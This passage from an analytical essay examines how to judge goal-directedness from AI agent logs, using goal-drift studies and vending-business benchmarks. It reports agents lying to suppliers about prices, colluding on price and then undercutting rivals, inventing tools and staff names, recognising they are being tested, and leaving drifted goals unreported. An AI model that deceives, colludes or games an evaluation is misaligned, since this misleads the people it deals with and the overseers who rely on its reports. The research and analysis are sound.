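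Even this precaution can fail. Suppose the other three options would each attract the same number of visitors, while the broken form attracts none. The agent chose the worst option every time, so assuming that it wants to keep visitors away predicts its choices perfectly. Basic MEG gives an agent that reliably avoids a goal the same score as one that reliably pursues it, so the loop again scores 13.9, this time against the correct goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to behaviour worse than random. Anyone using MEG on agents that might loop should use that version, but shouldn't take a large negative score as proof of sabotage.

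Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a goal from behaviour, has a related weakness. Its classical form assumes optimal behaviour, and later forms assume that mistakes follow a particular statistical pattern. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

### Comparison with random behaviour

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a single goal. They look at an agent's policy, its complete rule for what to do in every situation, and compare two ways in which it might have arisen. One is to pick a reward at random and then find a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. The other is to pick the actions themselves at random. The score is

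$$G=\frac{P(\text{policy}\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\text{policy}\mid\text{random actions})}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a trained classifier gives to the first origin, when both are equally common in its training data. If the classifier is 80 per cent sure that a policy came from a reward, $G$ is 4. If it can't tell, $G$ is 1.

Xu and Rivera tested this in 10,000 artificial environments with ten states and four actions. In each state, one action left the agent where it was. The most informative feature was how often a policy took that action, and policies that took it more often tended to score lower, so the measure penalises the simplest kind of loop. It doesn't penalise all cycles, because any fixed policy must eventually repeat itself in an environment with finitely many states and no randomness. A good policy may travel to a rewarding area and then circle there.

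For language models, they used a looser analogy. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, on maths problems, with feedback either on every token or only on one or ten random tokens. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish these kinds of training, even on a different set of maths problems. This is evidence about how the models were trained, but Xu and Rivera didn't show that the models with sparse feedback pursued goals more than the others. In the artificial environments, their classifiers had failed at the corresponding comparison between sparse and dense rewards.

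An ordinary log contains too little information for either version. It covers only the situations the agent encountered, and it doesn't record internal activity.

### Goal drift in long runs

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that is easier to apply to long runs. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. The agents in the study managed a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies in it. Some stocks suited that goal and others suited a competing one, such as maximising profit, so every purchase was evidence of which goal the agent was following.

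Each agent first did a baseline run with no pressure to change goals. Drift through action is the share of its budget the agent invested in suitable stocks during the baseline, minus the share it invested in them during the test. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the portfolio that remains in unsuitable stocks at the end. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per setting.

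The scoring method sets negative scores to zero before averaging, which introduces a small upward bias. If half of the runs differ from their baselines by +0.1 and half by −0.1 by chance, the average drift should be zero, but this method gives 0.05. Small positive scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

In one experiment, agents received emails and news stories favouring the competing goal for 30 trading quarters. When the instructions simply stated the assigned goal, agents told to minimise emissions ended with drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit ended with scores of 0.51 to 0.93. Drift was significantly lower when the instructions described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal".

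Another experiment resembles outcome devaluation. The agent's final goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a step towards that goal. Once the fund had grown large enough, profit no longer mattered, and the agent was supposed to sell its high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones. Drift generally increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of 240 runs. But after the longest profit phase, with added pressure from emails and news, it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction because it bought cleaner stocks without selling its high-emission ones.

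The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its goal at the end of each run, and it never stated a drifted goal. A reader who relied on its answers would have missed the stocks it had left unsold. Inaction is easy to overlook in a log because it leaves no step to label, so the analyst should list what the agent ought to have stopped or undone after its goal changed.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues erased the agent's context at the switch but left its portfolio alone. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced the profit phase with a meaningless text of equal length, most drift scores were much lower. The drift therefore seems to occur because the agent continues the pattern it sees in the record of its own earlier actions. They also replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number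 of such replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores weren't statistically significant.

An analyst can calculate a drift score from existing logs if they can sort the actions by the goal they serve and have a comparable baseline run. For the museum agent, the score could compare the share of a £200 budget spent on Saturday talks with and without emails from a colleague who wants to promote Friday concerts. A real agent's actions will often serve both goals or neither, which makes them harder to sort than trades in two groups of stocks. Arike and colleagues advise against using their trading test to compare later frontier models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

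### The limits of inferring goals from behaviour

Even unlimited logs from one setting may not determine what an agent would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an agent that always chooses what it believes is best. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. The task is to predict what it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The table gives success rates calculated from the example's equations.

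| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under another set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything an observer could see in ordinary patients, and both lead the AI to choose B for them. With the second drug, one set leads it to choose B and the other leads it to choose A. Watching more ordinary patients wouldn't show which set the AI has.

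Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out a choice. In the example, 40 per cent of ordinary patients already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment B works in all of them and A in half. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure, so the observer has to allow for B failing in all of them and A working in all of them. B's success rate could be as low as 40 per cent and A's as high as 20 + 60 = 80 per cent, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90 per cent of patients had that blood pressure, and B still worked in all of them and A in half, B's worst case would be 90 per cent and A's best case 45 + 10 = 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

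Predictions from a log are therefore safest in circumstances the log already covers. The result still allows an analyst to judge whether an agent responded sensibly to an error in the log, but it counts against extending that judgement to very different settings. This is a good reason to rerun the agent with one thing changed. The proof also assumes that the agent understands the effects of its actions in the observed setting and chooses optimally. Real agents often do neither, which probably makes them harder to predict.

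Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. One of their arguments is that the same behavior fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Similarly, the museum agent may want more visitors or a pleased curator, and its log fits both goals as long as higher attendance pleases the curator. Rerunning the agent with a curator who is indifferent to attendance can separate these two goals, but no set of reruns can separate every possible description. An analyst should therefore say which alternatives the evidence excludes.

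In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so MEG gives every mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

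Their argument about several agents is stronger. In the models behind MEG, one agent's choices don't affect any other agent's. But if two mice compete for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Such a score would therefore be very hard to calculate in the AI Village, where agents constantly respond to one another.

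They also argue that looking inside the model doesn't avoid the problem, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights couldn't identify which task each had learned. Xu and Rivera used internal activity instead of weights, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs.

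Rajcic and Søgaard consider human readings of reasoning logs too subjective. They propose using realistic simulations to observe how persistence and other behaviour change under different constraints, which is close to rerunning an agent with one change. They concede that simulations will lose relevance as people find new uses for agents. They also accept existing measures as tools if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. This position is fairly close in practice to that of MacDermott and colleagues, who also treat a goal as a useful basis for prediction.

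An analyst can check how far to trust a measure by trying it on agents whose goals are known. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) does this for inferring motives and beliefs, using 17,400 episodes from simulated agents with 36 known behavioural profiles. For the museum agent, an analyst could give some copies a different goal and check whether the score distinguishes them from the others.

### Where researchers have used each measure

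Goal drift is the only measure designed for goal-directedness that comes from long runs resembling open-ended agent work, but the runs took place in a simulation with two sharply opposed goals.

| Measure | What it needs besides a log | Where researchers ran it | Open-ended agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of abilities (Everitt and colleagues) | Tests of each subtask and a random baseline | Block building | No |
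| Falling tower (Everitt and colleagues) | A staged setback | Block building | No |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | The results of actions the agent didn't take | A small grid | No |
| Reward-to-random ratio (Xu and Rivera) | The full policy or internal activity | Artificial environments, simple games and Llama-2-7B | No |
| Goal drift (Arike and colleagues) | Baseline runs and actions sorted by goal | Simulated stock trading, with histories of up to about 90,000 tokens before scoring | Partly |
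| Net worth | A record of money and stock | Vending-machine businesses | Yes, but it measures success alone |

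## A worked judgement: agents running a vending business

Several groups have had agents run small businesses for months of simulated time and have published parts of the logs. These excerpts are a good test of the whole procedure because they come from real runs in which the goal is open-ended and obstacles are frequent.

### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email and sets prices. A sub-agent simulates the person who stocks the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, weather, season and day of the week.

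A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, though it can save notes in three kinds of memory. Each model did five runs. One person also did the task once, for five hours.

| Model or person | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
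| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

These results describe early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the table.

Many of the failures began the same way. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine. The goods often did not arrive until later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Checking the storage again a few hours later would have solved the problem. Since different models faced nearly the same obstacle, their responses are easy to compare.

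The harness also affected the logs by sending the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools" whenever a model replied without calling a tool. Simulated time advanced only when the agent used a tool, so an agent that had given up could produce hundreds of messages while no simulated time passed. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent misjudged a delivery, declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. After that it answered the prompts by insisting that there was no business to operate. Those answers amount to a single refusal, repeated because the harness kept prompting the model.

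### Six runs from early 2025

| Run | Main evidence | Rival reading | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, best run | Orders took account of stock, sales rates and cash | A fixed daily routine | Strategy, with a lasting error in restocking | Fairly high |
| Sonnet, permits | Blamed the site and set about finding another | Drift into side-errands | Strategy on a false belief | Fairly low |
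| Haiku, emails | Daily demands to one supplier with ever-shorter deadlines | Deliberate pressure | Looping after the first few emails | High |
| o3-mini, typed calls | Announced tool calls without making them for about 1,300 messages | A harness that hid the error | Looping | High, but the cause is unclear |
| GPT-4o mini, no fee | Waited for the next day instead of selling | Waiting for deliveries | Probably looping | Low |
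| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gave up, then worked out why restocking had failed | A lucky change | Abandonment, then strategy | Moderate |

In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock, how fast it sold and which products sold best, and noticed that sales rose at weekends. In one email it revised an order to 60 cans of Red Bull, citing limited cash, 46 units left and average sales of six or seven a day. At that rate the remaining cans would last about a week and the new ones another nine days, so the order was a sensible size. Sonnet followed much the same routine every day, and a simple rule could trigger a reorder whenever stock ran low. But a rule that looked only at stock would not have adjusted the order to the cash available.

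Sonnet also wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never retrieved one. The summaries may still pass the use test, because Sonnet's 30,000 tokens of context took 51 days on average to fill, so a summary could have stayed in view for about seven weeks without being retrieved. Only notes older than that were clearly useless to the agent. The averages in the Red Bull email may have come from one of the summaries. With the full log, an analyst could check whether the figures in the orders match those in the notes.

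The permits run is harder to judge. Sonnet's machine sold little because the agent hadn't worked out how to stock it, but the agent attributed the low sales to the machine's location. It looked up permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number for the business and set up meetings with vendors about other sites and business models.

The analyst can ask whether the actions would have helped if the agent's belief had been true. If the site had been bad, moving would have made sense and a permit would have been a necessary step, so this looks like strategy based on a careless diagnosis. The analyst should grant only beliefs that the agent stated before it acted, because otherwise the analyst could justify any behaviour by imagining a belief that fits it. Confidence in this judgement is limited because Backlund and Petersson describe the run without quoting it. If the log shows that the sub-agent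 had already reported an empty machine and the agent ignored this, drift is the better verdict.

Haiku also acted on a false belief, but its actions fail the same test. It checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day. In early notices it gave the supplier 30 days before legal action, but in a later one it gave one second and demanded $30,926.50, including $154 for 77 days of site fees.

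Escalation is a real tactic in disputes, so the first few emails may have been strategic. But suppliers in the simulation reply only after a day has passed, so a one-second deadline couldn't achieve anything that a longer one hadn't. Haiku probably had about $200 left when the dispute began, so even if the supplier had kept the money, an agent trying to save the business should at some point have bought stock elsewhere.

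Haiku later seemed to change its approach by telling its sub-agent to prepare a court filing and a press campaign, but the sub-agent could only stock the machine, collect cash, set prices and report the inventory. An exact-match detector would have missed all of this.

The o3-mini run is a loop by any definition. After similar trouble with a delivery, the model began typing out that it was advancing to the next day instead of calling the tool that does so. The harness returned its usual prompt each time, and the exchange continued for about 1,300 messages, roughly half of them from the harness. Yet the run is poor evidence of how o3-mini responds to errors, because the prompt didn't indicate that the previous call had failed to run. Advancing the day may even have been sensible, since goods in transit arrive as time passes. A fairer test would restart the model from the first typed-out call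 and return a clear error message.

In one test of GPT-4o mini, only the daily fee was removed, which should have left the agent more money for stock. Sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the fee had pushed the agent to work. If so, the agent was responding more to the threat of losing money than to the goal of making it.

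That reading is uncertain, because three of the model's five ordinary runs also failed early. Without the fee, the agent can't go bankrupt, so an idle run that would otherwise have ended can continue to the message limit and add more waiting to the log. The paper doesn't quote the logs of these runs, and the verdict would change if goods were usually on their way while the agent waited.

Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 700 messages later it was writing pleas for something to do. It then began to write about itself as a character in a story, and the character checked the inbox. At message 1081 it noticed that an email about the delivery had arrived after it had tried to stock the machine. Gemini instructed the sub-agent to restock and made some sales.

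The persistence came from the harness, which had kept prompting the model for more than 800 messages. Gemini may also have returned to its inbox by chance, since a model that produces enough varied text will probably mention email eventually. Its use of the email is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because the date explained the earlier error and restocking was the right response. The obstacle codebook handles this run badly because it doesn't count a stop as abandonment if the agent returns later. Applied literally, that rule would mean Gemini's giving up was not coded as abandonment. Annotators should keep the abandonment code when the agent returns only because the harness kept prompting it.

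### What net worth hides

Vending-Bench's main score is net worth, which adds the agent's cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Only one of Sonnet's five runs ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth. The best run was worth at least the average of $2,218 and had at most $500 in cash, so at least $1,718 of its value was in unsold stock or money the agent hadn't collected.

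The log shows that when the machine ran low, the agent ordered new products instead of moving goods from its storage, so the stock kept growing. Buying at the wholesale price turns cash into stock of equal value, so the rise in net worth had to come from profitable sales. But the score didn't penalise the agent for goods it might never sell. Someone who looked only at cash would have called the run a failure, while net worth alone would have hidden the ordering mistake. Plotting cash, stock and units sold separately shows both the profit and the mistake.

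An agent that does nothing can also end with a higher net worth than one that trades. Sonnet's lowest result, $476, is exactly what remains of $500 after twelve daily fees and no trade. GPT-4o averaged $335, although it sold at least 108 units in every run.

The problem persists with newer models and other businesses. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of running an online shop, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money of the 18 models tested but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

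### Current models on Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores an agent only on its bank balance after a simulated year, and includes this rule in the prompt. Stock left in storage no longer adds to the score. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. A run contains 3,000 to 6,000 messages and many more obstacles than in the first version, so a complete log should be much better evidence of strategy.

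In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The rules have changed since 2025, so these figures don't measure progress since then. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the models of early 2025 slowed down.

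The published excerpts mostly concern misconduct, and some of them are strong evidence of strategy. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its own supplier and failed to get. That supplier matched the false figure.

Because the model might have misremembered, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Another email, from day 200 of a different run, is evidence of lying even without the model's reasoning. It listed prices that a former distributor had supposedly charged, and every one was 78 to 80 per cent of the real price. Errors of memory would have varied much more. These episodes were clearly strategic, but Andon Labs chose them as examples of deception, so they can't show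 how often Opus 5.5 negotiates this way or how well it handled the rest of the year.

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, agents compete in the same street. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a contest in which each agent bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals to agree not to sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14. A price one cent below the agreed minimum strongly suggests that the agent expected to take the others' customers. But undercutting by a cent is common in stories about price wars, so the agent may have been repeating a familiar pattern. To test this, a rerun should vary what the agent stands to gain, for instance by giving it too little stock to serve extra customers.

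Second-hand accounts of these contests need checking. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average of $11,182 for Opus 5 in the same contest, but Opus 5 averaged that amount when it ran a machine alone.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5 planning to sell wholesale to a competitor and so lock it "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". An analyst would need to see later steps in which the agent supplies the competitor and uses that position to influence the competitor's prices before calling this useful resource gathering.

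Low scores are also ambiguous. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. An agent that refuses to lie to suppliers has fewer ways to get a low price, so its balance can be lower even if it pursues the goal just as consistently.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ranked only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts.

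Some suppliers in the simulation fail, so if the agent expected this, small orders were a reasonable way to limit its losses. The low balance is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. The full log would show whether the orders shrank after the agent began to suspect its suppliers or were small from the start. Either way, a model that has memorized how the simulation calculates sales may behave differently in a real shop.

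### Machines in real offices

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven real vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. Customers could talk to the agents on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. Those interventions make it harder to tell whether an agent was following a strategy or looping, because it may have changed course only after a person told it to.

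In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 ran a "happy hour" in which it offered everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Another customer had earlier asked it to put scores for "trust" and "business" in every message, and Andon Labs thinks it prioritized these scores over profit.

The excerpt clearly shows that the agent wasn't pursuing profit. It may have been trying to raise the scores, or it may have been agreeing with whatever customers suggested. The second explanation better fits the fact that the agent first offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000, then raised the credit to $50,000 as soon as the customer objected. Running the same conversation without the scores would help separate the two explanations. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, but only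 after somebody had questioned whether the promotion was affordable.

Task-list churn appears in a vending business run by several agents, one of which acted as chief executive. Customers wanted refunds, which only Andon Labs' staff could make, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The chief executive, also Claude Sonnet 4, declared a "nuclear payment" crisis and created many notes and tasks that Andon Labs calls practically meaningless. It was reasonable to wait for the staff, but repeatedly writing tasks about the wait was churn. Confidence in this judgement is only moderate because the report includes the agent's reasoning but not the notes. Applying the use test would require the notes and the steps that followed.

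A verdict can depend heavily on whether the agent's reasoning is visible, as two fabrications show. A GPT-5 agent claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and, when questioned, supplied the tool's name and inputs. It may have been deceiving the questioner to achieve something, or just continuing a false account consistently. The excerpt doesn't include its reasoning, so we can't tell which. The gpt-oss-20b agent invented a pricing team. When a customer asked for names, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had none, then made up four. It knew the names were false, but its reasoning doesn't show any aim beyond answering the question.

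Anthropic's Project Vend, a collaboration with Andon Labs, put Claude in charge of a vending business in Anthropic's office. Radio Royal reports that the agent hallucinated often. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive. That business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke.

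These accounts are enough to conclude that the agent failed, but not to tell whether it was following a strategy. The purchases may have been aimless, the agent may have expected the office to buy the goods, or customers may have persuaded it to order them. People in the offices that Andon Labs supplied tried to trick the agents several times on most days. To choose between these explanations, an analyst would need the customers' messages, the agent's reasoning before each purchase and its response when the goods didn't sell.

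Sales figures alone are even less informative. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run real businesses. One sells funeral programmes and has lost $503 on two sales. New businesses often lose money at first, so the analyst needs to know whether the agent changed anything in response.

### A year of online selling

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run a simulated online shop for a year. The agent had two chances to act each day and could list up to 50 products. Refunds and bad reviews arrived days after the sale, so the agent had to connect them with earlier decisions. Each model did three runs with ReAct, a minimal harness, and three with Hermes, which adds planning, memory and other tools.

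The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with average assets of about 59,500 yuan, or 27.3 per cent of the average for three people with no experience of online selling. Across the eight models, average assets were 53.3 per cent higher with Hermes.

Shi and colleagues also ran a simple program that removed products with supply problems or no sales for a week, then chose replacements using keywords from the daily market report. The program out-earned six of the 16 combinations of model and harness. An agent can evidently make a respectable profit in this shop without choosing actions for their expected effects, so final assets are a poor test of strategy.

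The amount of activity is also a poor test. In its least active 30 days, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes used the shop's tools on an average of only 22 per cent of its chances to act across three runs, yet it earned the most. The fixed routine acted every time and earned less than half as much. A drop in activity is a reason to read that part of the log, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent gave up.

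Shi and colleagues describe several individual runs without quoting them at length, so the verdicts here depend on their reading of the logs.

| Run | What the agent did | Verdict | What the full log would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with Hermes | Decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then did nothing on 355 of its 523 remaining chances to act | Abandonment | What it was trying to do on the other 168 |
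| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cut prices on reliable products to get more good orders and restore the shop's rating | Strategy | Whether it revised the prices once the rating recovered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Hermes | Cut its listings from 47 to three, expecting the rest to attract more customers | Strategy on a false belief, or gradual withdrawal | Whether it checked sales after each cut |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | Mistook day 285 for the end and stopped filling empty slots on day 282 | Strategy on a false belief | Whether it filled them again after finding the mistake |

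The Opus 4.8 run is the hardest to judge. The simulator calculates each product's orders separately, so removing one listing doesn't send its customers to another. A listing's exposure also declines with age, to about 46 per cent of its peak after 114 days. Unless demand or the shop's rating improved, the remaining products should have sold less over time, the opposite of what the agent expected. Opus kept notes in which it marked its theories as validated or rejected. It was pursuing a mistaken strategy if it compared sales before and after each cut and misread the results, but if it never checked, the theory may have been little more than an excuse for doing less.

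Qwen3.7-Max's mistake about the date is in effect an accidental devaluation test. A new product has little time to earn money if the year is about to end, so an agent that adds products for their expected profit should stop adding them. Qwen stopped, though 83 days actually remained, and recognised its mistake once the calendar passed day 285. If the log shows that it then began filling the empty slots again, this would be some of the best evidence of strategy in any of these runs, because the agent would have changed its actions both times their expected value changed. The pattern in a single run could be coincidence, but an analyst could test this by restarting copies from day 282 and giving half of them the correct end date.
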